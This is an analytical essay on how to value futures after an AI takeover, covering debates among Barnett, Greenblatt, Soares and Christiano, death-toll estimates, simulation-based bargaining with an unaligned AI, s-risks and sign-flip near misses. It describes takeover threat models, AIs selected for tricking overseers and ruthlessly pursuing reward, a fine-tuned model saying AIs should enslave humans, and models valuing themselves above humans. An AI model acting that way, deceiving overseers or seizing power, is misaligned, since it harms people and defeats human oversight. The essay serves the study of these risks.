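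Another commenter, Rohin Shah, put the case for alignment into a toy model. There are a million possible sets of values, one of which is yours. Humans collectively hold a thousand of them, including yours, and an aligned AI gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random selection from the million, so the expected weight on yours is 1/1,000,000. The aligned AI is therefore a thousand times better by your standards, even if few humans agree with you.

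The factor of a thousand depends on the AI drawing its values at random, which Barnett's argument about training data gives a reason to doubt. If there were a 50% chance that the AI drew its values only from the thousand that humans hold, the expected weight on your values would be about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI would be only twice as good as the unaligned one. Barnett's own response was that the values of future human generations are uncertain too, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. Shah agreed that this was a worry but expected future humans to share much more of his background than an unaligned AI would.

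Other readers thought total utilitarians should support alignment even if Barnett is right about the averages, because humans who keep control can still hand over to AIs later. Suppose a human civilisation is worth 1, and an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. Both have an expected value of 1. If humans keep control, find out what an AI civilisation would be worth and act on it, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If there is only a 10% chance that they would act on what they learned, it is 1.05. Barnett objects that the option to hand over later is worth little to someone who doubts that humanity would use it well.

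This dispute depends on G as much as on M. Barnett's near-neutral verdict holds only if most of the aligned future's resources go to ordinary consumption, while Greenblatt's position requires at least a few powerful people to reflect and to care about the universe as a whole. Neither has much evidence about how humans would behave with that much wealth.

### Aliens at 50–90%, AIs that take over at 10–30%

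The two had already given estimates in the comments below Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). On 23 December 2023, Greenblatt wrote that turning the universe over to aliens would achieve perhaps 50–90% of the value of human control. For AIs that end up taking over, he estimated 10–30%. He attributed most of the loss with aliens to uncertainty about their values, including the chance that they would be sadistic or lack empathy. He was also fairly happy with the idea of dogs raised to human intelligence, if people did it carefully.

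Barnett found it bizarre to rank AIs below aliens, because developers train AIs on human data and try hard to align them, and nobody does either for aliens. Greenblatt replied that his estimate covered only AIs that had succeeded in taking over, and that their success was strong evidence that the attempt to align them had failed. He asked Barnett to imagine an AI that had spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality text. Its developers had then selected it aggressively for results, which in practice favoured versions that tricked their overseers and ruthlessly pursued reward. (Counting each token, or fragment of a word, as one second, he estimated that AIs at the time trained for up to about three million years.) He also thought aliens seemed to be in a position similar to humanity's, so swapping places with them would be fair, and he felt this less strongly about AIs.

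Barnett didn't accept that a takeover was strong evidence of bad values, and he noted that evolution and culture also reward deception. Yet he roughly estimated that an unaligned AI built immediately would have 15% of the value of an aligned one, which falls inside Greenblatt's range. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Barnett was scoring futures by everything he cared about, including the people and communities that exist now. His 15% therefore isn't an estimate of M on the impartial view that he analysed in 2024. Greenblatt said he had spent about one day thinking about how much worse a takeover would be, so his range is a considered guess. It is still useful because it comes from someone who worries about takeover and doesn't score it at zero.

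### What current models' values can tell us

Barnett's claim that AIs absorb human ideas of value from their training data is partly testable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a set of utilities that explained the choices. They found that the preferences were largely coherent, and more so in larger models. Most people would reject some of these preferences, such as a model valuing itself above humans.

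However, survey answers are an unreliable guide to what a model values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested common ways of measuring models' cultural values and found that the results changed with the format of the question.

Values that a model shows after one round of training may not survive the next. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. This result supports half of Barnett's claim, because the retrained model was still using human concepts and sounded much more like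 a human villain than a paperclip maximiser. But a small amount of extra training had changed which of those concepts it favoured.

Even if we measured today's models perfectly, we would learn more about p than about M, because the AIs that take over won't be a random sample. Suppose 90% of advanced AIs have broadly humane values and a 2% chance of taking over, while 10% are ruthless and have a 50% chance. Humane AIs account for 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8 percentage points of takeover risk, and ruthless ones for 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 points, so about 74% of takeovers would be by ruthless AIs. If both kinds were equally likely to take over, as they might be if humane AIs thought they could run the world better than humans, only 10% of takeovers would be by ruthless AIs. The value of knowing that most models are humane therefore depends on how strongly humane values deter an AI from seizing power, which surveys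 of models' preferences don't measure.

### Building an estimate of M from its parts

Instead of guessing M directly, an analyst can break it into four parts and multiply them. In the table below, an empty universe is worth 0, and the best possible use of the whole reachable universe is worth 1. Both columns are illustrations, not forecasts. In the low case, the AI fills space with machinery and creates a few dull minds along the way. In the high case, it has absorbed a good deal from human culture and devotes half its resources to flourishing minds.

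| Part | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AIs, or beings they create, have experiences | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Share of resources that goes to such lives, if there are any | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| How well those lives go, compared with the best use of the same resources | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Overlap with human values: how much of that welfare humans would value on reflection | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| M (the product) | 0.00006 | 0.288 |

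The last part is for evaluators who care about more than happiness, such as those who would place less value on a galaxy of identical blissful machines. A total utilitarian who counts only welfare should set it to 1, which gives 0.0003 and 0.36. For her, overlap between the AI's goals and ours matters only through its effect on the other three parts, so including it here would count it twice. The third part can be negative if the lives are bad.

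The high estimate is 4,800 times the low one. The share of resources accounts for a factor of 50, how well the lives go for a factor of 8, the overlap for 4, and the chance of experience for only 3. Soares's view of AI consciousness implies a chance of between 5% and 6%. Using that instead of 0.3 would raise the factor for experience to about 16. The share of resources would still matter more than consciousness, although people argue about consciousness far more.

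Someone who is unsure which case is closer to the truth should multiply the parts within each case and then average the products. If the two cases are equally likely, M is about 0.144. Averaging each part first and then multiplying gives 0.034, less than a quarter of the right answer, because it ignores that the favourable values occur together. The average also depends almost entirely on the high case. An evaluator who accepts the values in both columns can put M below 0.01 only by giving the high case a probability under about 3.5%.

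To compare M with G, she also has to estimate what share of the best possible value an aligned future would achieve. If it would achieve 60%, M is worth a ten-thousandth of G in the low case and 48% of G in the high case. Someone persuaded by Barnett might think humans would spend nearly everything on their own consumption and achieve only 10%. M would then still be worth less than a thousandth of G in the low case, but almost three times as much as G in the high case.

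## Valuing what happens to the people alive at the time

The four-part estimate of M leaves out the people who are alive when the AI takes over. On the impartial view, eight billion people are too few to affect a total that covers billions of galaxies. But most people worry about the fate of those eight billion when they hear that AI could end badly.

An AI that has taken over could kill everyone, spare everyone, or do something in between. Christiano's 2023 probabilities imply that about half of takeovers would kill most people. Soares sees no plausible takeover in which people avoid something he would count as death.

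### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that cares nothing for humans or any other sentient life. It would have uses for the things that keep people alive, even though it would have no wish to harm them. Soares recalls, without rechecking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI in a hurry could use that energy to launch its first space probes sooner. It might also surround the Sun with energy collectors or take it apart, and the Earth would then freeze. The AI could use the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, so the Sun's far larger supply wouldn't protect anyone.

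Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks the first would find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. He also doubts that they could survive by being useful. Humans keep cows partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's matter into something better. The horse population fell sharply once people had cars, and horses remain because some people like them. An AI that could rearrange matter well enough would replace humans with better trading partners, or with machines it doesn't have to pay.

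According to this argument, people survive only if the AI values having them around more than it values whatever it could make out of them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### What it would cost to spare them

Christiano didn't dispute, in a reply below the post, that a completely indifferent AI might kill everyone. He argued that very slight concern for people could be enough to prevent it, because killing them would gain the AI only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. We can check that fraction against what cosmologists know about the reachable universe.

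Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even light leaving Earth today can reach only those galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, because the expansion of space is accelerating. There are about 20 billion of them, less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. One galaxy is one 20-billionth of the reachable total. According to *A Map of the Universe*, our own galaxy has on the order of 200 billion stars, so an AI that left it to the eight billion people alive today would give each of them about 25 stars. *A Map of the Universe* also estimates that about 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach of our radio signals. A trillionth of that is two billion stars, or one for every four people.

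The Sun alone is a vastly smaller share, so the AI's main loss from sparing people would be delay. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its early industry while galaxies move out of reach. Ord finds that the reachable region loses about one light year of radius and about three galaxies each year, or one part in 5.5 billion of its volume (3 ÷ 16.5 billion). Christiano guessed that the delay would be more like a month than a year. A month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or roughly one part in 70 billion, which is within his range. If burning the biosphere brought the whole expansion forward by ten days, the AI would gain about one part in 200 billion.

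These figures assume travel at close to the speed of light and the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Slower probes would reach fewer galaxies, but a short delay would probably still reduce the total by only a tiny fraction.

An AI may care too little about people to give up even a tiny share of its resources for them. A reader of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) suggested the example of an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing everyone would lose this AI eight billion points, the value of eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them. But if an average galaxy has 100 billion stars, a month's delay would lose it 25 billion stars. That is about 3,000 times as many as it would give up to keep everyone alive,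 so it would wait only about a quarter of an hour.

An AI like this would look for a way to use fewer resources to keep people alive. Greenblatt suggests that it might boil the oceans while keeping humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources. He thinks preserving the Earth itself would probably take less than a billionth.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

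Christiano thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, because preferences form in messy ways. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend much more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing strangers, or to respect gods they doubt exist. He said he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care at all.

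Soares answered that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to build an improved version of that thing instead of leaving the existing people alone. Humans who set out to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and the result would no longer be the original. In Soares's view, an AI that replaces people with an optimised copy has killed them.

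So the disagreement is partly about what the AI would care about. An AI would have a reason to keep existing people alive if it were reluctant to kill or respected what they want, but not if it only wanted happy human-like beings to exist, since it could make new ones. Christiano's examples include both kinds of concern, and nobody knows which training would be more likely to produce.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, questioned Soares's point about rivals, arguing that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human with little more than the resources needed to keep the humans alive. He also objected to telling people that AI will almost certainly kill them if this isn't true, because most people care much more about whether they and their families die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares replied that he suspected people would change their minds on reflection.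 He said he couldn't confidently rule out humanity getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but that this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

Slight concern for people also doesn't help much if the AI has urgent reasons to kill them. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but an AI that fell a few days behind its rivals could lose most of its share. A weak AI might also kill people to win, or to carry out threats. Other AIs might dislike humans, want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre, or be too impatient to wait.

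### Whether anyone else would pay

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if it expected to be paid for doing so, for example by aliens it might later meet who would like humans to exist. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens later. The reader who proposed the points example thinks few aliens would be kind in the way this requires, since they would have to mind the loss of humans in particular and not be satisfied with a trillion happy beings elsewhere.

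Payment might also come from civilisations that the AI never meets. In acausal trade, two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a concrete version:

1. Civilisations that succeed at alignment run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
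2. If a simulated AI takes over and then permanently commits itself to leaving the humans alone, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe.
3. If it harms the humans, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over in reality has to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Suppose it values planets linearly and thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is q. Sparing the Earth loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated, so it should spare the Earth whenever 10q is greater than 1 − q, which means whenever q is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

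Matolcsi quotes and answers several objections from Soares. One is that there may be too few successful civilisations to rescue the failed ones. If humanity were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, only one world in about 4 × 10²² would make it. Even if that world gave away all of its 2 × 10²¹ stars, each failed world would get about a twentieth of a star. Matolcsi replies that we should count every civilisation roughly like ours, including those that were better prepared from the start. If 1% of such civilisations succeed and each devotes a billionth of its resources to rescue, there are about 20 billion stars for each failed world. That would easily make up for the loss of a solar system, but it is slightly less than the 25 billion stars lost through a month's delay. Matolcsi recognises that delay may be the real loss to make up for, and thinks survivors could be persuaded to devote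 up to one part in ten million of their resources.

Future humans might not want to spend anything. Matolcsi accepts that someone who values resources linearly loses by giving up ten planets to save one. He wants to commit himself now because he fears that his future self, safe and a million years older, will no longer see the point. Commenters doubted that anyone can bind their future self, and one compared such a commitment to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books. Another pointed out that an AI that had won could run its own simulations, in which ruthless AIs prosper, and expected bargaining to leave humans with a share proportional to their chance of having won, however many simulations either side ran.

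Matolcsi doesn't think humans can rely on the scheme. An AI might refuse to take simulations seriously, or kill billions of people while rushing to take over before anyone could stop it. But even an unreliable scheme would count against near-certain extinction if some AIs found the argument persuasive and some survivors were willing to spend the resources it requires. There is little evidence about how likely either is.

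### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He counts it as death if the AI changes people's minds drastically without their consent, but not if it uploads people who would agree to it on reflection. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that many or most people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
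|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% | No separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No separate figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The 51% in the last row combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that about 35% of people do. For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own concern or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because AIs are racing each other or never get round to such a minor priority. That makes a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has such a motive and it is enough. He raises this a little to account for AIs that care more strongly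 or don't want rapid industry, which leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

The reader who proposed the points example would put Greenblatt's 85% at 10–15% at most, because he thinks an AI that cared about people in a way they would welcome would probably not have taken over. Using 12% lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68% to about 10%.

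In a later reply to Greenblatt on LessWrong, Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks the death toll would be either very low or nearly total. He argues that people would resist as the oceans boiled, so the AI would have to exterminate them to stop them. Their hospitals, armies and power grids would limit the deaths for a while and then fail together. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share.

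Levin's 89% seems to depend on what he counts as a takeover. He also gives a 29% chance of extinction or a few survivors in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If he counts the first two outcomes, and only those, as takeovers, and half of people die on average in the second, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. On this reading, every takeover kills at least 1% of people. Christiano and Greenblatt think there is a real possibility that a takeover would spare nearly everyone, so part of the gap between 50% and 89% may come from different definitions of takeover.

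### One outcome, two values

Suppose an AI takes over, leaves one galaxy to the people alive, and fills the rest of the reachable universe with machinery that feels nothing. We can value this outcome on two scales. On the impartial scale, an empty universe is 0 and the best use of all 20 billion reachable galaxies is 1. On the scale that counts only existing people, everyone dying now is 0 and the lives they would have with aligned AI are 1. Suppose their lives after the takeover are worth 0.8 to them on the second scale.

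| Outcome | Impartial view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned future | 1 | 1 |
| Barren takeover, everyone lives on in one galaxy | 0.00000000005 | 0.8 |
| Barren takeover, everyone dies | 0 | 0 |

The impartial figure is based on the assumptions that value adds up linearly and that the survivors eventually use their galaxy as well as possible. On a bounded scale, that one galaxy alone could be worth almost 1.

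The person-affecting figure depends on what survival involves. If people would live for a thousand years under aligned AI but only another forty under the AI that took over, someone who counts only years of life would lower the 0.8 to 0.04.

Greenblatt says that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change anyone's actions much. This is true on the linear impartial view, where the difference adds at most 0.00000000005 to M. On the person-affecting view, M is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 if 25% die and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if 90% die, so a takeover loses 40% of the value of an aligned future in the first case and 92% in the second. Preventing the deadlier takeover is therefore worth more than twice as much, and the difference also matters for deciding whether to build superintelligence at all.

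An impartial evaluator can still learn something from whether people survive. An AI that spares them out of concern for sentient beings may also create good lives in other galaxies, which could raise M substantially. If it spares them only because someone gives it something in return, their survival is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

A single probability of "doom" leaves all of this out. If the chance of takeover is 20%, Greenblatt's estimates imply that each person has, on average, a 10% chance of dying from a takeover, and that the chance of a takeover causing human extinction is 5%. Someone who gives a probability of "doom" could mean any of these three numbers.

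Two people who give the same probability of doom can mean very different things by it. Suppose Ana and Ben both put doom at 20%, but Ana expects a takeover that spares everyone and Ben expects one that kills everyone. If all other futures are worth 1 and a takeover leaves nothing of value apart from any survivors' lives, both forecasts are worth 0.8 on the impartial view, to nine decimal places. On the person-affecting view, Ana's is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and Ben's is worth 0.8. If they reported the chance of extinction instead, Ana would say 0% and Ben 20%, even though an impartial evaluator would consider their forecasts equally bad.

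## Valuing outcomes worse than an empty universe

The four-part estimate of M can be negative, because an AI might create large numbers of bad lives. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, measures the scale of an s-risk against the long-term future as a whole. The group's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people who discuss only extinction and utopia miss how much extinction scenarios could differ in the suffering that follows.

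### Three ways to fill a universe with suffering

An AI that is indifferent to suffering could still cause a great deal of it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) calls the likely victims "tools". These might be robots that can feel, minds simulated for an experiment, or insects that settlers spread to other planets. Factory farming is a precedent, since people developed it to produce meat, not to hurt animals. If an AI used a thousandth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies to run minds that suffered, that would be 20 million galaxies.

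We don't know whether minds like these would suffer by default. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure in animals because a single injury can prevent all of an animal's future offspring, while no single meal can add as many. Designers of digital minds wouldn't face that pressure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think designers could remove most of the minds' suffering while keeping most of their productivity. Even a little concern for these minds would then prevent much of the suffering, but an AI that had taken over might not have any concern for them.

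Suffering could also come from threats. An agent that knows another agent cares about suffering can threaten to create it unless the other hands over resources. Carrying out the threat gains the first agent nothing, but it may have committed itself in advance to make the threat credible. The second agent may have committed itself never to give in, so that threatening it is pointless. If each makes its commitment before learning of the other's, the suffering happens even though neither wanted it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such conflicts to use few resources, since they are bad for everyone. DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of their article, is less confident, because game theory offers several explanations of how rational agents can miss deals that would benefit them all.

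The people or AIs in control might also be cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most people would rather others were happy, and note that societies have laws against hurting people but none against helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to hurt some powerless group and 95% objected, the 5% would mostly fail. That protection disappears if one of the 5% becomes a dictator, and DiGiovanni worries about dictators who can extend their lives or upload their minds. People may also approve of cruelty without seeing it as cruel. Brian Tomasik, writing on Reducing Suffering, gives the example of believers who for thousands of years have thought it just for God to torture most of humanity forever.

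Deliberate cruelty is probably rarer than indifference, but it could produce far more suffering from the same resources. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and only a fraction of that goes into conscious experience, with even less going into the most intense moments. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that minds built purely for extreme experience might be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing it than minds built for work. If minds built to suffer were a thousand times more efficient, a cruel ruler with 0.1% of the universe could cause as much suffering as an indifferent one who filled all of it with miserable workers.

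### An AI that almost gets its goal right

In a near miss, nobody intends harm. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, discussed on LessWrong in May 2012, gives several examples. One AI loves humanity but concludes that it should put humanity down like a sick old dog, so it releases a virus that makes people intensely happy until they die. Another cuts people's brains apart because the two hemispheres want slightly different things. Its author, a game developer, compares the designs around a friendly AI to a minefield and doubts that programmers could cross it, because even simple software agents do unexpected things.

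Not all of these horrifying examples are worse than an empty universe. The virus gives everyone a happy death, leaving nobody alive, so someone who adds up welfare would score the outcome at about zero. The draft therefore makes a stronger case that near misses can be grotesque than that they are astronomically bad.

One reader restated the argument in three steps. Designs close to a friendly AI can be much worse than random AIs that just kill everyone. Human error makes it all but certain that people will build something bad, even when they think the design is good. So it isn't obvious that working towards friendliness helps. Another reader answered that people aren't competent enough to get that close, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills everyone. The argument does need builders within a fairly narrow range of competence, good enough to get close but not to succeed.

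Tomasik later described two cases that are clearly worse than an empty universe. In the first, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then makes the universe as bad as possible by human standards, and the more accurate the description, the worse the result. In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures have severe depression or anxiety. The same resources would produce far less suffering than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

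Tomasik admits that SignFlip is a toy example. Error-correcting memory would stop a cosmic ray from flipping the sign, and independent teams could check each other's work. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, an IT worker on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign told a colleague that a phishing email was "legitimate". By his own account he had meant to type "illegitimate", and the slip did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done.

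The risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between no alignment work and perfect alignment work. A near miss is very unlikely with no work, because the AI pursues something unrelated to human values, and it can't happen with perfect work, because the AI is aligned. More work could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows where the peak is.

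Tomasik also shows why goals about suffering are especially dangerous if reversed. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. An AI that minimises suffering can remove only that millionth, but a reversed version would add nearly all the rest. On this simple calculation, the goal does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. A goal of maximising only happiness would be safer in this respect, because its reversal would only remove happiness, and there may not be much to remove. A goal of maximising happiness minus suffering lacks this protection, because its reversal would also maximise suffering.

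He isn't sure that near misses are the main source of s-risk. An AI that got human values mostly right might at least avoid creating the worst kinds of agony. A paperclip maximiser would simulate minds in agony if that helped it make paperclips.

### Keeping a design far from its opposite

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes a design principle to guard against a reversed goal. He calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if its outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Under his principle, developers should choose designs that no simple error could turn into such an AI. An AI that contains an exact description of human values, V, breaks this rule because a single sign error could make it maximise −V. It also breaks the rule if it is open to extortion, because an enemy could use V to identify the most effective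 threat.

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AI's goals. The developers could tell the AI that the worst possible event is for somebody to write a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of the AI's goals flips, it fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But he doesn't think this would work, because the AI would realise that nobody would ever write the string if its own goals didn't mention it, and so would have a reason to drop the decoy when building its successor. A better decoy might be a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway. The developers would then have to set its weight so that the AI spent only a little effort preventing it.

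He prefers to leave out the dangerous information. An early AI could carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects on the world that its operators had not approved. It would not need a full description of human values, or to know which outcomes people consider worse than death. People who labelled examples for it could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of such an AI's goals wouldn't point it towards torture, because it would have no way to distinguish torture from other bad outcomes, such as a universe full of paperclips.

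Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI's design can stay well away from ordinary existential risk, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is one simple failure away from destroying it. But he thinks it's reasonable to stay well away from outcomes worse than death, because they are a much narrower set.

Two readers raised two problems in comments on Arbital, another site that carries the text. The first is that an AI that scores death and torture alike won't prefer death to torture if it has to choose between them. The second is that values are mostly comparisons. An AI can't learn that people value being free of pain without comparing that state to being in pain, so it is hard to teach it what people want without also teaching it what they dread.

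The second problem has become more pressing since 2017. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including detailed accounts of what people fear most. Developers who start from such a model can't keep that information out of it, so any separation has to come from its goals. The experiment by Betley and colleagues is a small warning that a little extra training can upset those goals.

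### Whether the worst is as bad as the best is good

If an empty universe is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, the worst future could be worth −1, −100 or something lower. Its value depends partly on how much suffering a given amount of matter and energy can produce, and partly on how heavily the evaluator weighs that suffering.

Some people think that suffering is simple, in that intense pain is terrible without anything else, whereas a good life may be ruined if one part is missing, as the fragility argument holds. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka's comparison that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure would not be very good, but a world containing only intense physical pain would be very bad. Someone who agrees would expect the same resources to produce more disvalue than value.

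A reader on LessWrong objected that "easier to achieve" doesn't mean "larger". The extra ingredients of a good life may be hard to specify but take very little matter or energy to make once someone knows how. In that case, the simplicity of pain makes bad futures more likely, because an AI can produce them by accident, but has little effect on how bad the worst one is. An analyst who cites simplicity both to score the worst outcome at −100 and to raise the probability of bad futures needs a separate argument for each.

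Suffering-focused moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. DiGiovanni argues for them using the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, one world might have a million people whose lives are worth +100 each, for a total of 100 million. A second might have ten million people in torment, at −100 each, and 200 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.01 each. Its total is −1 billion + 2 billion = 1 billion, so anyone who simply adds up welfare must call the second world ten times better.

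Counting suffering double brings the second world's total down to zero, but adding another 20 billion barely good lives would put it ahead again. The only sure way to block the conclusion is to hold that no amount of mild happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. The strictest such views extend this to all happiness. They violate the continuity condition behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern method, so no finite number can represent how bad torment is. Critics reply that these views seem plausible only because people can't imagine very large numbers of happy lives. DiGiovanni answers that evolution would also have favoured people who thought life was worth its pains, whether or not it was.

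Everyone else can use a gamble to make the number concrete. Scoring the worst outcome at −100 means treating extinction as equal to a gamble with a 1 in 101 chance of the worst outcome and a 100 in 101 chance of the best. Someone who would choose a gamble with a 5% chance of the worst outcome and a 95% chance of the best over extinction should score the worst outcome no lower than −19.

Soares's estimates show how much depends on the score given to Strong Dystopia, the worst bin. In his scenario where humans stay in control without superintelligence, the top two bins contributed about 0.48 to the total value, and Strong Dystopia had almost no probability. Suppose that means 0.1%. If Strong Dystopia is worth −1, it subtracts a negligible 0.001. If it is worth −100, it subtracts 0.1, about a fifth of the value from the top two bins, and if it is worth −480, it cancels that value entirely.

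Others disagree with estimates like Soares's on probability as well as weight. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. Their category is broader than Strong Dystopia, since severe suffering on an astronomical scale could fall well short of the physical maximum. Miserable tools would probably belong in Weak Dystopia, and it is easier to see how they might come about than how a whole universe of optimised torment would. A near-zero probability of Strong Dystopia therefore doesn't imply a near-zero probability of s-risk.

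### When alignment work could lose value

The danger of a near miss can outweigh the benefit of alignment work. Suppose a misaligned AI would by default leave an empty universe, worth 0, and an aligned one would produce the best outcome, worth 1. Some piece of alignment work raises the probability of the best outcome by 5 percentage points and that of a near miss worth −100 by 0.1 percentage points, both at the expense of the empty universe. The work adds 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to the expected value of the future and subtracts 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, a net loss of 0.05, even though it raises the chance of success 50 times as much as the chance of a near miss.

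The next table keeps the 5-point gain and varies the other two inputs.

| Probability moved to the near miss | Near miss worth −1 | Worth −10 | Worth −100 | Worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | +0.0499 | +0.049 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 points | +0.049 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| 1 point | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.95 | −9.95 |

The work breaks even when the value of the near miss equals the negative of this ratio: the points moved to the best outcome divided by the points moved to the near miss. With 5 points and 0.1 points, that is −50. If the work moved 20 points to the best outcome instead of 5, it would lose value only if the near miss were worse than −200.

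The result is very sensitive to valuing ordinary misaligned AI at 0. Suppose such an AI would run enough tools that suffer to make its future worth −1 instead. Moving 5 percentage points of probability to the best outcome now gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and moving 0.1 percentage points to the near miss loses 0.001 × 99 = 0.099, so the work roughly breaks even. If the default is −10, the same work gains 0.55 and loses 0.09, so it is clearly worth doing. Someone who worries about near misses but scores every other misaligned AI at zero may therefore get the wrong answer, because a fairly small amount of by-product suffering is enough to reverse it.

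The calculation also covers only one piece of work. Suppose that piece leaves the chance of success at 5% and of a near miss at 0.1%, and that later work raises the chance of success to 90% and cuts the chance of a near miss to 0.01%. With the default back at 0, the first piece alone is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, but the whole programme is worth 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. Near misses are therefore a stronger objection to alignment work that people expect to leave half finished than to alignment work in general.

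None of these inputs comes from data. Nobody has measured how often a failed attempt at alignment would produce a worse outcome than making no attempt. The arithmetic still shows that an analyst can't dismiss near misses just because success is much more likely.

### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

If some futures are worse than an empty universe, preventing extinction could make things worse on average. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction makes things better on average, at least for causes of extinction other than AI. They start from the impartial view and assume that nearly all the value or disvalue lies in futures where people or their successors settle space.

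Extrapolating from the present doesn't settle whether the future would be better or worse than an empty universe. In one model, humans and animals like today's spread to other planets. That future has positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative value if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because small wild animals, whose lives may be mostly bad, then count for more.

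Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is that future agents' preferences might be parallel to what we would want on reflection, orthogonal to it (they care about things we find neutral), or anti-parallel (they value what we think is bad), and that the first two are likely while the third is very unlikely. Even a paperclip maximiser would not consider flourishing life bad in itself. Agents with parallel preferences would use many resources to produce as much value as they could, while agents with orthogonal preferences would cause harm only as a side effect. Good futures should therefore be further above zero than bad ones are below it, even if good futures are not the majority.

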